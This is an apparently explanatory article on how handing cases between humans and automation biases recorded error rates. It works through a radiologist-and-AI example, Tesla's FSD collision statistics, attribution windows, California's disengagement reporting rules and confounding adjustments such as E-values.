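The automation's error on all cases minus its recorded error equals the share of cases handed over times the difference in automation error between handed-over and kept cases. This follows from the definition of an average, so it holds however the human and the automation divide the work, as long as the record contains the automation's own errors on the cases it keeps.

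The radiologist reads 220 of the 1,000 scans, so *s* is 0.22. The program would have misread 0.4 of her 40 easy scans and 36 of her 180 hard ones, a total of 36.4 errors in 220 scans, so *G* is 16.55%. The difference between *G* and *K* is 15.06 points, and 0.22 times 15.06 is 3.31 points.

The same formula applies to the earlier confidence-threshold example. The program would have misread 19.5% of the 400 scans it handed over, so the bias is 0.4 × (19.5 − 2.0) = 7 percentage points, the difference between its all-case error rate of 9% and its recorded rate of 2%.

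With the roles exchanged, the same calculation gives the radiologist's bias. The program handles 78% of the scans, and she would have misread only 0.74% of those. Her all-case rate is therefore lower than her recorded rate by 0.78 × (8.27 − 0.74) = 5.87 points. The two biases have opposite signs, so they add up when the rates are compared. The program's recorded error rate is 6.8 points lower than the radiologist's, but her all-case rate is 2.4 points lower than the program's.

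Logs normally supply *s* and *K* but not *G*, because somebody else handled the cases that *G* covers. If the program can read the radiologist's scans afterwards without affecting any patient, the hospital can measure *G* directly. Otherwise, the hospital has to estimate *G* or settle for worst-case limits by assuming that the program would have got all of the missing cases right or all of them wrong.

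A small share of handovers doesn't guarantee a small bias. If the program handed over only 2% of its scans but would have misread all of them, a recorded error rate of 1.49% would be almost 2 points too low, and the all-case rate would be more than double the recorded one.

Palomba and colleagues prove a similar-looking formula for a different gap, the one between the team's accuracy and the accuracy of the model alone. This gap equals the share of cases the model defers times the average gain in accuracy on those cases when a human answers instead. In the hospital, the program would misread 16.55% of the scans it defers to the radiologist, and she misreads 8.27% of them, so her gain is also 8.27 points. Multiplying that by 0.22, the share of scans deferred, gives 1.82 points, the difference between the program's error rate of 4.8% and the team's 2.98%.

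Their tests on existing datasets show how much a team average can hide. On a set of everyday images, when the model deferred about a tenth of the cases, having a human answer raised accuracy on those cases by 26.5 percentage points, but the team's overall accuracy would rise by less than 3. On galaxy photographs, humans did worse than the model on the deferred cases once it deferred more than about 30% of the images. On chest X-rays, deferral produced a clear gain for male patients but no statistically significant gain for female patients. The result for female patients does not show that deferral had no benefit, since an effect can miss significance because the sample is small.

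### When the bias is zero or reverses

The bias is zero if the automation hands over nothing, or if it would do equally well on the cases it hands over and the cases it keeps. Random handover meets the second condition on average. If the hospital had chosen the radiologist's 220 scans at random, she would have received about 176 easy and 44 hard ones, and the program's recorded rate would have been close to 4.8%.

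The automation's rate can be unbiased even when handover is non-random. Suppose the radiologist takes scans from patients she has treated before, and these scans are as hard for the program as the rest. Then *G* equals *K*, and the program's recorded rate is correct. The radiologist's recorded rate may still be wrong, because knowing those patients could make their scans easier for her. An evaluator should therefore check each party's rate for bias separately.

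The bias reverses when the machine gets the harder work, as it might on an understaffed night shift. Say the program keeps 600 easy and 180 hard scans, and the radiologist reads 200 easy and 20 hard. The program's recorded rate is 5.38%, which is 0.58 points above its all-case rate. The radiologist's recorded rate is 1.36%, so the program seems to make errors about four times as often as she does, when on the same cases it would make them only twice as often.

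These results make trends hard to interpret. Suppose the radiologist learns which scans the program tends to get wrong, takes ten more of them, and gives the program ten easy ones instead. The program's recorded rate falls from 1.49% to 1.24%, even though the software hasn't changed.

Better software can also have a higher measured error rate. Suppose an update halves the program's error rates to 0.5% on easy scans and 10% on hard ones, making it as good as the radiologist. The staff come to trust it and leave it 700 easy scans and 100 hard ones. Its measured error rate is now 13.5 errors in 800 scans, or 1.69%, up from 1.49% for the old version.

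Something like this may have happened to Tesla's highway record. The major-collision rate with FSD (Supervised) on highways rose by 17% between 2024 and 2025, from 0.101 to 0.118 per million miles, while the rates on other kinds of road fell by about 40%. The highway change is not statistically significant, because the 2024 rate is based on only 29 collisions. The increase could be due to chance, worse software, or drivers who began leaving the system on in heavier traffic and worse weather. Road class alone is not enough to tell which.

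### Adding the failures that the supervisor prevented

Suppose the radiologist now also checks the program's 780 reports, which she has so far left alone, and corrects half of their 11.6 errors before they affect a patient. If the hospital counts only errors that reach patients, the program's recorded rate falls to 0.74%, while its all-case rate without her is still 4.8%. The gap grows from 3.31 to 4.06 percentage points, entirely because she intercepted those errors.

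The hospital can remove this part of the bias by counting the reports she corrected, but a car produces no such report after a takeover.

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with the system on and has 2 crashes and 98 takeovers. Without supervision, the system would have had 2 crashes if none of the takeovers prevented a crash, and 100 if every takeover prevented one. The unsupervised crash count is therefore between 2 and 100, assuming each takeover prevented at most one crash and caused none.

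A range this wide allows almost any conclusion. If people driving the same miles by hand would have had 5 crashes, the supervised system, with 2, is safer than those drivers. But if just 4 of the 98 takeovers prevented a crash, the system would have had 6 crashes without supervision, making it more dangerous than the drivers.

To narrow the range, the evaluator has to find out how many takeovers were necessary. Reviewers might watch video of each one, or engineers might simulate what the car would have done next. If they find that 30% of the takeovers would otherwise have ended in a crash, the estimate is 2 + 0.3 × 98, or 31.4 crashes per million miles, almost sixteen times the recorded rate of 2.

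Nearly all of this estimate comes from the reviewers' judgement. Raising the share of takeovers they judge necessary from 30% to 40% adds 9.8 crashes, while one more recorded crash adds only 1. If they reviewed a random sample of 20 takeovers and judged 6 necessary, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. The estimate could then be anywhere from about 17 to 51 crashes, even if every judgement was correct.

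The share may be far below 30% for an ordinary fleet. Most of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded were planned manoeuvres or had no clear explanation. But takeover counts can also be much higher than 98, and then even a small share is enough to far outnumber the recorded crashes.

Trends in both crashes and takeovers are more informative than the trend in crashes alone. Tesla reports that off-highway collision rates fell between 2024 and 2025 while drivers also disengaged the system less often. More attentive supervision could explain a fall in crashes, but it would probably produce more takeovers. When both rates fall, both ends of the range fall too. This is reasonable evidence that the software improved, provided drivers did not start using it on easier roads. It doesn't show how often the system would crash without supervision.

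### What can break the range

The lower limit of 2 is correct only if no takeover caused a crash. A startled driver may grab the wheel and swerve into a car that the system would have passed safely. If one of the 2 crashes happened this way, the unsupervised count could be as low as 1. The evaluator should therefore review the crashes as well as the takeovers.

Uncounted crashes can make the lower limit too low. Under Tesla's five-second rule, if the system steers the car into trouble and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, the crash is not counted in the 2. The senators' letter raises this concern about drivers who have to disengage the system just before a collision because it is behaving dangerously.

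The true number of unsupervised crashes could exceed the upper limit of 100 if the log doesn't record every rescue as a takeover. A driver can prevent a crash without switching the system off, for example by pressing the accelerator halfway through a left turn, and a count of disengagements might not include that. The evaluator should therefore add pedal presses and steering corrections to the 98.

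The count should also include deferrals, because they rely on the driver just as takeovers do. A car's design determines what it would do if it had nobody to hand control to. Tesla's system, for example, slows the car to a controlled stop when a driver ignores repeated warnings. That may be harmless on an empty street, but it could cause a crash in the fast lane of a motorway.

A takeover can avert more than one crash if the driver keeps control for a long time. Someone who switches the system off when snow begins to fall might drive the next forty miles by hand, and the system might have crashed twice in that distance. Those forty miles are not part of the million driven with the system on. It is cleaner to count only the crashes that would have happened in the moments after the takeover, and to treat the rest of the snowy drive as a matter of how miles are allocated between the driver and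 the system.

Even a perfect review of the takeovers would therefore give the unsupervised crash rate only for the miles on which people chose to use the system. To extend it to all miles, the evaluator needs the allocation formula again. Suppose people drive a fifth of all miles themselves, and the system alone would crash 100 times per million miles on those. The estimate for all miles is then 31.4 + 0.2 × (100 − 31.4), or about 45 crashes per million miles.

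## Recording handovers and assigning outcomes to them

The estimate of 45 crashes per million miles depended mainly on a judgement about what share of takeovers prevented a crash. To make that judgement, reviewers need more detail about each takeover than they can get from a disengagement log that records only when the system switched off.

### What to log

The driver who took the wheel at the roadworks and hit a barrier ten seconds later is a good test case. A full log entry for her handover might look like this.

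| Item | Her entry | What an evaluator cannot estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07, after 38 minutes with the system on | Whether a later crash falls inside an attribution window |
| Who started it | The driver, by turning the wheel | How often the system depends on a person noticing trouble unprompted |
| Stated reason | "Cones ahead, didn't trust it" | How many takeovers corrected an error and how many avoided a hard case |
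| Conditions before it | Motorway, dry, daylight, lane closure ahead | How much of a difference in crash rates comes from the case mix |
| State in which control passed | 95 km/h, drifting left, 40 metres from the first cone | Whether the driver could still have avoided a crash |
| Later outcome | Hit barrier after 10 seconds, airbag fired | Any error rate at all |
| Exposure | System 60 km, driver 0.25 km, split by road and weather | Rates for either party, as opposed to counts |

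The driver's stated reason for a handover is the least reliable item in the record. A driver who says "Didn't trust it" is reporting what they expected, but the system might have got through the cones. Drivers also forget, or give the reason that makes them look careful. Collecting the reason by voice within seconds helps, as does having a reviewer classify the video without hearing the driver's answer. If the two disagree, the log should include both.

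The log should also record conditions during driving without a handover. Rain seems to prompt takeovers only if its share of takeovers, say 30%, is much higher than its share of all driving.

The car's state when control passed to the driver affects how to interpret the crash. The car was travelling at 95 km/h, 40 metres from the first cone, so she had about a second and a half before she reached it. If the log began when she touched the wheel, this would look like an ordinary manual crash. Wang and Zhou could compare the automation's braking with a human driver's only because their recordings began ten seconds before each takeover.

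The outcome entry has to follow one definition, unlike Tesla's comparison of its own airbag crashes with federal data on towed vehicles. Tesla claimed that its cars went ten times farther between crashes than the average driver when using FSD or the older Autopilot. At Reuters' request, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using airbag crashes on both sides and got a figure of about three times (Reuters, 2026). He warned that because of other flaws in the method, even this doesn't show FSD to be three times safer. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

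Outsiders lack exposure data more often than any other item. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal ask the regulator to make companies disclose miles travelled, numbers of vehicles, road types and operating conditions. With this information, outsiders could at least calculate separate rates for motorways and city streets.

### Five seconds or thirty

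An attribution window is the time after a handover during which an outcome still counts against the party that gave up control. Tesla's window is five seconds, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30. Tesla would therefore have to report the roadworks crash to NHTSA as involving its system, even though it counts the crash as manual in its own statistics.

Koopman quotes Tesla as saying that the five-second rule accounts for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. He replies that people can take much longer to perceive and respond to an unexpected danger.

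Both arguments fit deferrals better than takeovers. If the system switches itself off because of sun glare, the window starts while the driver is still working out what is happening, so her reaction time matters a great deal. In a takeover she has already reacted when the window starts, so the main concern is how long the problem she inherited can last. A car that has drifted towards a cone may hit it within two seconds, but one that the system has left in the wrong lane before a junction may force the driver across traffic 20 seconds later. A five-second window would miss any collision that resulted.

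A long window, by contrast, can count unrelated collisions against the system. Suppose a driver switches the system off to leave the motorway, stops at a red light, and 25 seconds after the handover a lorry runs into the back of her car. A 30-second window would include this collision, although the system probably had nothing to do with it.

NHTSA can tolerate such coincidences more easily than Tesla can. According to the senators, NHTSA describes its reporting order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and says it did not design the order for comparing companies. Its investigators can review a reported crash and discard it if it is irrelevant. Crashes counted in a published rate usually don't get that review, so NHTSA's use of 30 seconds doesn't prove that Tesla should use the same window in its rates. Koopman is still right about the direction of the effect, since a longer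 window can only add crashes to the system's record.

### How much a few reassigned collisions matter

In North America in 2025, Tesla counted 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles with FSD (Supervised), and 12,668 in 24,990 million manual miles in cars with active safety features. That is 0.200 collisions per million miles with the system and 0.507 without it. The rate ratio is 0.39, so the collision rate was 61% lower with the system. These figures pool all types of road, and the rates differ considerably between types.

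Suppose that 1% of the manual collisions, about 127, happened soon enough after a handover to be assigned to the system. The system would then have 509 collisions, or 0.266 per million miles, and manual driving would have 12,541, or 0.502. The ratio of the system's rate to the manual rate would rise to 0.53. This reassignment would raise the system's rate by a third because there were originally 33 times as many manual collisions as system collisions.

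| Share of manual collisions reassigned | Collisions moved | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 |
| 0.5% | 63 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 127 | 0.53 |
| 2% | 253 | 0.67 |
| 4.3% | 545 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the break-even point, where both rates equal the rate for all the driving combined, which is 13,050 collisions in 26,902 million miles, or 0.485 per million. At that rate, the system would have had about 927 collisions in its 1,912 million miles, 545 more than Tesla counted. The system's apparent advantage would therefore vanish if about one in 23 of the collisions counted as manual should have been assigned to the system.

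These shares are hypothetical. The real share could be far below 1%, and Tesla could find it by counting the collisions that happened five to 30 seconds after the system turned off. Outsiders can't do this because, according to Reuters, Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret.

Some of the collisions that a longer window adds will be coincidences, and an evaluator can estimate how many. If drivers switch the system off once every 10 miles, they would do so about 191 million times in 1,912 million miles. If they then average 40 mph, they would cover 0.28 miles in the extra 25 seconds after each switch-off, or 53 million miles in total. At the ordinary manual rate, about 27 collisions would happen in those miles by chance.

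If the longer window added 127 collisions, roughly 100 of them would therefore need another explanation. The system might have caused them by handing over a car already in trouble. Drivers might also have switched it off because the road ahead was getting dangerous, which would produce extra collisions even if the system had driven perfectly. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators need the log entries on conditions and on the car's state at handover.

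An evaluation that attributes collisions in the 30 seconds after a handover to the system should also attribute the miles driven in those seconds to it. Reassigning the 53 million miles along with the 127 collisions gives a ratio of 0.51, instead of the 0.53 obtained by reassigning only the collisions.

It is better not to rely on a single window. An evaluator can group collisions by the number of seconds since the handover and compare each group's count with that for manual driving in similar conditions. Any excess should shrink with time, and the window can reasonably end where the excess disappears. Even without that analysis, a company could publish its ratio for windows of 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, so that readers could see whether the conclusion depends on the window chosen.

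The right length for the window also depends on the work. If a program reports a scan as clear and a doctor takes over the patient's care, a missed tumour may not be found for a year. A bug that a coding agent wrote may surface weeks after a programmer finished the change by hand. A 30-second window would miss both errors, but a one-year window could also include new tumours and other people's bugs. To tell these apart, reviewers would have to look at the original scan or find out who or what wrote the faulty line.

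### Collisions and near misses that go missing

Tesla's collision data come from messages that its cars send automatically. Koopman points out that a severe enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends them, and he knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. The senators add that Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damage to a car's communication systems can affect which events it captures.

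Tesla argues that its assisted and manual miles share the same telemetry, and this does make unreported collisions matter less when comparing the two. If the cars failed to report 10% of collisions in both groups, both rates would be too low but their ratio would be unchanged. If they failed to report 10% of collisions with the system on and 5% of manual ones, perhaps because people use the system more at highway speeds, the true ratio would be 0.42 instead of 0.39. Reassigning 1% of manual collisions changes the ratio much more.

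The same defence doesn't work for Tesla's comparison with the average US driver. According to its safety page, Tesla bases the average driver's figure on a federal sample of police-reported collisions, and police can report a crash whether or not the car's transmitter survived.

The loss is also much worse for deaths than for major collisions overall. Suppose 20 collisions destroyed the transmitter while the system was on, and 10 of them were fatal. Adding all 20 to the 382 would raise the collision rate by only 5%, but a count of deaths based on telemetry would have missed all 10 fatal collisions. Tesla does not publish deaths separately, saying that the automatic reports don't show whether anyone died. Koopman replies that the company has to report deaths to NHTSA anyway, and could get a sample of injury and fatality rates from its own insurance business.

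Matching telemetry to police and insurance records would recover many of the missing crashes. Another remedy is to store the data in the car. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles, requires a separate recorder that keeps at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision in read-only form. Manufacturers must preserve the data for three years. As worded, though, the requirement applies to collisions that happen while the car is driving itself. It would seem to exclude a crash ten seconds after a takeover, though evaluators need recordings of such crashes most.

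Outsiders could check some of Tesla's counts against the crash reports that NHTSA publishes, but Koopman and the senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details. The senators asked NHTSA why it allows the redactions, and whether it has evaluated the five-second window and the effect of lost telemetry.

Even complete crash data, with any attribution window, would leave out takeovers that prevented a collision. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Reuters did not see the clips, and employees saw only what managers assigned to them, so we can't tell from their accounts how often this happened. Such takeovers belong in the handover log, with "no collision" as the outcome, so that reviewers can judge what the driver prevented.

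### Why disengagement counts mislead

Counting disengagements is simpler than this, since every rescue that switches the system off adds one, but the count depends heavily on the supervisor. For that reason, the common practice of reporting miles per disengagement and treating a higher number as better is wrong in many cases.

Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 200 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 20 times. The first company gets 500 miles per disengagement and the second gets 5,000, so the second company's software looks ten times better. The second company's testing is probably more dangerous, because its drivers may take over too late.

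The choice of routes also affects the figure. A company can raise its figure by testing on wide suburban roads, and will lower it by seeking out difficult junctions, even if it does so to improve its software. If investors or journalists rank companies by the figure, every company has a reason to choose easier roads and discourage its drivers from intervening.

Miles between driver interventions can also be a noisy measure within one company. Reuters describes two large screens in a Tesla office in Utah that displayed this figure for FSD. One former employee said it went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Software updates may explain some of that movement, since employees said each one improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Changes in routes and drivers could produce the same pattern.

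Companies could also apply the same definition of a disengagement honestly and still count quite different things. California's old rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a switch-off after the technology failed or when safe operation required it. This excluded a driver switching the system off to buy a coffee. Whether it included a driver taking over near a wobbling cyclist could depend on whether the company thought safety had required it.

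### What California changed in 2026

For years, the California Code of Regulations required companies testing autonomous vehicles in the state to file annual disengagement reports. Companies had to describe the circumstances of each disengagement, state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started it, and give each vehicle's autonomous miles for every month. Rules California adopted in April 2026 abolished these reports.

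The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* states that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the old rule's own definition. This mismatch suggests that there was little agreement on what the reports contained. The industry had opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued for measures more directly connected with safety. Its criticism was sound on this point, even though companies have an interest in reporting fewer events.

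The replacement is a monthly report of takeovers that follow a system failure. The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, including one that only degrades its performance. For each takeover, the company must give the time, the location and the cause of the failure, such as a software fault, the weather or construction. It must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. Separate monthly reports cover miles driven and hard braking. TÜV Rheinland's *USA* gives the rules' effective date as 28 April 2026. The reporting duties began 120 days later, on 26 August.

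The new hard-braking reports help evaluators because they use a fixed threshold and don't depend on a driver's caution. The company must report any braking stronger than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more. However, the new mileage reports still don't break down distance by road type, so evaluators can't adjust for easy routes.

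The biggest loss may be takeovers prompted by the system's errors of judgement. Suppose a car with working sensors and software misjudges a gap in traffic, and the test driver brakes. A company might reasonably say that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out. The data also leave out precautionary takeovers, although these show which situations drivers keep away from the system. Keeping those takeovers in the data and labelling them properly would have been a better fix.

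Neither the old nor the new reports cover FSD (Supervised), because California's testing rules apply only to systems at SAE Levels 3 to 5 and Tesla classifies FSD (Supervised) as Level 2.

### Remote assistance to driverless cars

A driverless car may still depend on people elsewhere. The California DMV distinguishes remote drivers, who steer, brake or accelerate from a distance, from remote assistants, who give the car information or a new goal when it cannot handle a situation. An assistant might see a blocked street through the car's cameras and tell the car to take another road.

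The DMV regulates assistants less strictly than remote drivers. It dropped a plan to issue each assistant a permit after commenters argued that assistants do not perform the driving task, and it explained that the vehicle keeps continuous control of the driving. That may be a good reason not to license them as drivers. For measurement, however, the car has still deferred part of the case, because a person made a decision that the car couldn't make, even if nobody steers the car remotely.

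California's testing rules require companies to report some of these deferrals. When a driverless test car stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to move it, the company must report how long it stood there and whether a remote assistant had tried to help. Applicants for a driverless permit must also describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly assistants respond, and the average and maximum delays in the connection. But none of the monthly reports includes how often a car signaled for help, received it and drove on.

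Without knowing how often driverless cars ask remote assistants for help, an evaluator can't tell how much of a fleet's safety record is due to the automation. One fleet might need help every 50 miles and another every 5,000, and both could have the same crash rate. If nobody answered, the first fleet might crash much more often, or its cars might stop and block the street. A usable log would record each request, the situation that prompted it, the assistant's answer, how long the answer took, and whether the car followed it. The log should also include crashes that happen shortly after an answer, since a remote assistant can give bad advice.

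Remote monitors who watch continuously raise a larger problem because they can step in without being asked. Reuters reported that when Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, it had safety monitors in the front passenger seats and others watching remotely, both able to take control. Employees in Utah could see on video when the remote monitors took over. The Next Web's estimate that these cars crash about four times as often as human drivers therefore excludes any crashes the monitors prevented. An evaluator would need a log of the monitors' takeovers to work out how many crashes they prevented.

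## Adjusting existing records for difficulty

A log that covers road, weather and traffic lets an evaluator compare the person and the machine on cases of similar difficulty. This can remove the distortion from allocation, at least for the kinds of difficulty in the log, but not the distortion from interception, because comparing similar cases doesn't show which crashes drivers prevented.

### Stratifying, standardising and weighting

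The hospital example is a good test of the methods because we know the error rates they should produce. Across all cases, the program's error rate is 4.8% and the radiologist's is 2.4%, but their recorded rates are 1.49% and 8.27%.

Stratification means sorting the cases into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and comparing the human and the AI within each. In the hospital, the radiologist's error rate is half the program's on both easy and hard scans.

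Standardisation combines the strata into one figure per party, using the same case mix for both:

standardised rate = sum over strata of (share of the stratum in the chosen mix × the party's error rate in that stratum)

With the hospital's full mix of 80% easy and 20% hard scans, the program's standardised rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%, and the radiologist's is 2.4%. The evaluator has to choose the mix. A hospital planning to use the program only on easy scans should give the easy stratum all the weight.

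Weighting each case gives the same result. Let *e* be the probability that the automation handles a case with given characteristics, which statisticians call the propensity score. Cases the automation handled get a weight of 1/*e*, and cases the person handled get 1/(1 − *e*). The program keeps 95% of easy scans and 10% of hard ones, so each easy scan it read counts as about 1.05 scans and each hard one as 10. Its 7.6 errors on easy scans become 8 and its 4 on hard scans become 40, for a total of 48 errors in 1,000 scans, or 4.8%.

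With two strata, weighting gives the same number as stratification but takes more steps. It becomes useful when there are many characteristics. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 strata, most of them nearly empty, but a statistical model can estimate *e* for every case from all ten conditions at once. If the model is wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

### What the methods assume

All three methods need overlap, meaning that the program must have kept some scans at every level of difficulty. If it had kept no hard scans, the records would contain no hard-scan results to multiply by 10, and any all-case rate would depend on a guess about how well the program reads hard scans.

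Thin overlap is nearly as bad. The 20 hard scans that the program kept account for 40 of its 48 weighted errors. With an error rate of 20%, the program could easily make 2 or 6 errors on a batch of 20 by chance, and the estimate for all scans would then be 2.8% or 6.8%, respectively. Some analysts limit the largest weights or drop the most extreme cases, which makes the estimate more stable, but it then no longer describes all the scans.

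The methods also assume that the record measures difficulty well enough that, within a stratum, whether the program or a person got a case is unrelated to how it would have turned out. Suppose the hospital's staff gave the program the 20 least difficult of the 200 hard scans, and it would have misread 30% of the other 180. Its true all-case error rate would be 6.6%, but stratifying by "easy" and "hard" would still give 4.8%, and no check on the recorded data would reveal the mistake.

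Recording more characteristics usually helps, but not always. If two scans look identical in the record and only one went to the radiologist, the reason was something outside the record. As an evaluator accounts for more of the recorded reasons, the remaining differences in who got a case depend more on unrecorded ones. *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* simulates a situation where balancing the measured factors makes the unmeasured ones less balanced.

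The characteristics should also describe the case as it was before anyone chose who would handle it. An evaluator can adjust for rain but not for how closely the car was following the one ahead, because the system may have caused that. Adjusting for it would remove part of the difference the evaluator is trying to measure.

### Tesla's collisions by type of road

Tesla publishes enough data to standardise its collision rates by road class. The figures below cover major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, in North America from January to October 2025. The manual miles were driven in cars with active safety features. Arterials are main through roads, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads serve individual addresses.

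| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 45.7% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 10.5% | 10.0% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 33.0% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 4.3% | 11.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 |
| All roads pooled | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

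The pooled ratio of 0.39 is lower than the ratio in three of the four classes, because FSD (Supervised) did more of its driving on highways. To correct for this, we can give FSD the manual road mix:

0.457 × 0.118 + 0.100 × 0.144 + 0.330 × 0.383 + 0.113 × 0.597 = 0.262

FSD would therefore have had 0.262 major collisions per million miles if its miles had been split among the classes of road in the same proportions as manual miles and its rate on each class had stayed the same. That is 0.52 times the manual rate of 0.507, so the adjustment lowers the apparent reduction in collisions from 61% to 48%.

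The calculation can also start from the miles that people drove with FSD. At the manual rates, those miles would have produced about 752 major collisions, and Tesla counted 382, a ratio of 0.51. This ratio addresses whether the system made a difference on the roads where people now use it, while 0.52 addresses what would happen if it took over the manual miles. The two ratios are close because arterials, where the system's advantage is much larger than on local roads, make up about a tenth of the miles in both groups.

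Chance is a minor problem here. If collisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio is about 0.46 to 0.58. Overlap is also good at this level of detail, because even the smallest cell, FSD on arterials, has 29 collisions.

So different road types explain some of Tesla's advantage, but far from all of it. The adjusted figure still depends on the company's five-second attribution window, and more heavily than the pooled figure does. If 1% of the manual collisions on each class of road should have been attributed to the system, the adjusted ratio would rise from 0.52 to 0.73. Manual collisions are concentrated on town streets, where the system has driven so few miles that the added collisions would raise its rate sharply.

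### Goodall's adjustment of the Autopilot figures

Before Tesla released crash rates by road class, outsiders had to use rates from other sources. Goodall examined Tesla's quarterly safety reports from July 2018 to March 2021, which gave one crash rate for Autopilot and one for manual driving with active safety features. On average, Autopilot's rate was 43% lower. Goodall knew how each mode's miles divided between faster and slower roads but had no Tesla crash rates for each kind of road.

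Goodall took the missing information from a large US study that had recorded 3,500 drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them. If a freeway mile has a risk of 1, then Autopilot's mix, with 93% of miles on freeways, has an average risk of 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07, and the national mix, with 28%, has an average risk of 1.73. For the first quarter of 2021, he multiplied Autopilot's 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles by 1.73/1.07, which gives 38.6. The manual rate barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because the road mix for manual driving was already close to the national one.

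The adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage across all eleven quarters from 43% to 10%. In the second and fourth quarters of 2019, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual rate.

These results depend heavily on the borrowed ratio of 2.01. With a ratio of about 2.3, Autopilot's average advantage would have disappeared. In Tesla's 2025 data, manual driving has 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them, which would have made Autopilot's adjusted rate about a third higher than the manual one. But in the study Goodall used, airbag crashes were slightly more common on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles against 26 elsewhere. Autopilot would have kept its whole advantage with those rates, though the rates come from only about nine crashes. Goodall chose a broader category, combining severe and police-reportable crashes, as the closest match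 to Tesla's definition.

His paper is therefore better evidence that the 43% was unreliable than that the right answer was 10%. It also concerns software that Tesla has since replaced. The 2025 figures are an improvement because they give collision rates for each class of road, so nobody has to assume that Tesla drivers follow a national pattern.

Goodall also adjusted for age, using a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Few owners were under 25, the age group with the highest crash rate, so adjusting to the age mix of all US drivers raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This affects comparisons between Teslas and the average American car, but not between Autopilot and manual driving, because he had to apply the same ages to both. If older owners use Autopilot more than younger ones, his adjustment doesn't account for that difference.

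### Differences within a road class

Standardising by road class still leaves differences in traffic density, weather, time of day and scene complexity, which Tesla admits it can't control for. The company calls road class a "meaningful proxy" for complexity but accepts that confounding may remain within each class. Time of day is a surprising inclusion, because Tesla counts collisions by the day and presumably knows the hour as well.

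These factors cause the "easy miles" problem that Koopman raised. If a driver switches the system off when it starts raining, the wet miles count as manual even though the car is still on the highway, so standardising by road class can't correct for the difference in difficulty. The commuters in the study by Cooper and colleagues did much the same on interstates.

Drivers and cars may differ too. Koopman divides the 6.4 billion miles that Tesla claimed for FSD by roughly 2.9 million equipped US vehicles and gets about 2,200 miles per vehicle over the system's lifetime. Many owners evidently use it little or not at all. Those who pay for it might be more mature drivers or live in richer areas with better roads. Tesla's FSD figures cover only vehicles with its Hardware 4 computer, while the manual figures cover every Tesla with active safety features.

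Koopman was responding to Tesla's November 2025 safety report, which separated only highway from non-highway driving. He complained that "highway" might mix interstates with state highways, where fatality rates can be five times higher. The four road classes in the later data partly address this complaint, but not his objection about easy miles. He concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find the system more dangerous than manual driving.

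The data still carry some information. An unrecorded difference in conditions would have to be large to turn a ratio of 0.52 into 1, and we can calculate how large.

### How strong an unmeasured factor would have to be

An adjusted ratio of 0.52 means that manual driving has 1.93 times the collision rate of FSD. Suppose the system had no effect on collisions and this whole difference came from one unrecorded factor, which we can call bad conditions. Let *a* be how many times more common bad conditions are in manual miles than in FSD miles, and *b* how many times they multiply the collision rate. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a limit on the false difference that such a factor can create. The ratio it produces cannot exceed

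*a* × *b* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The E-value is the size that *a* and *b* must both have, if they are equal, for this limit to reach the observed ratio. For a ratio *R* above 1 the formula is

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

and for a ratio below 1, as *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains, the evaluator first inverts it. Here that gives 1.93 + √(1.93 × 0.93), or about 3.3.

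So to explain the whole adjusted difference, bad conditions would have to be at least 3.3 times as common in manual miles, within the same class of road, and make a collision at least 3.3 times as likely. If either ratio were lower, the other would have to be higher. For example, if bad conditions were only twice as common in manual miles, they would have to multiply the risk of a collision by more than 25.

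VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend also reporting the E-value for the confidence limit closest to no effect, which is about 2.85 for the upper limit of 0.58. They set no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on what the study has already adjusted for.

An E-value of 3.3 is only a threshold for confounding, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the result is real. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) stresses this point and proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold. This requires some prior idea of how much the conditions differ, which Tesla's data don't provide.

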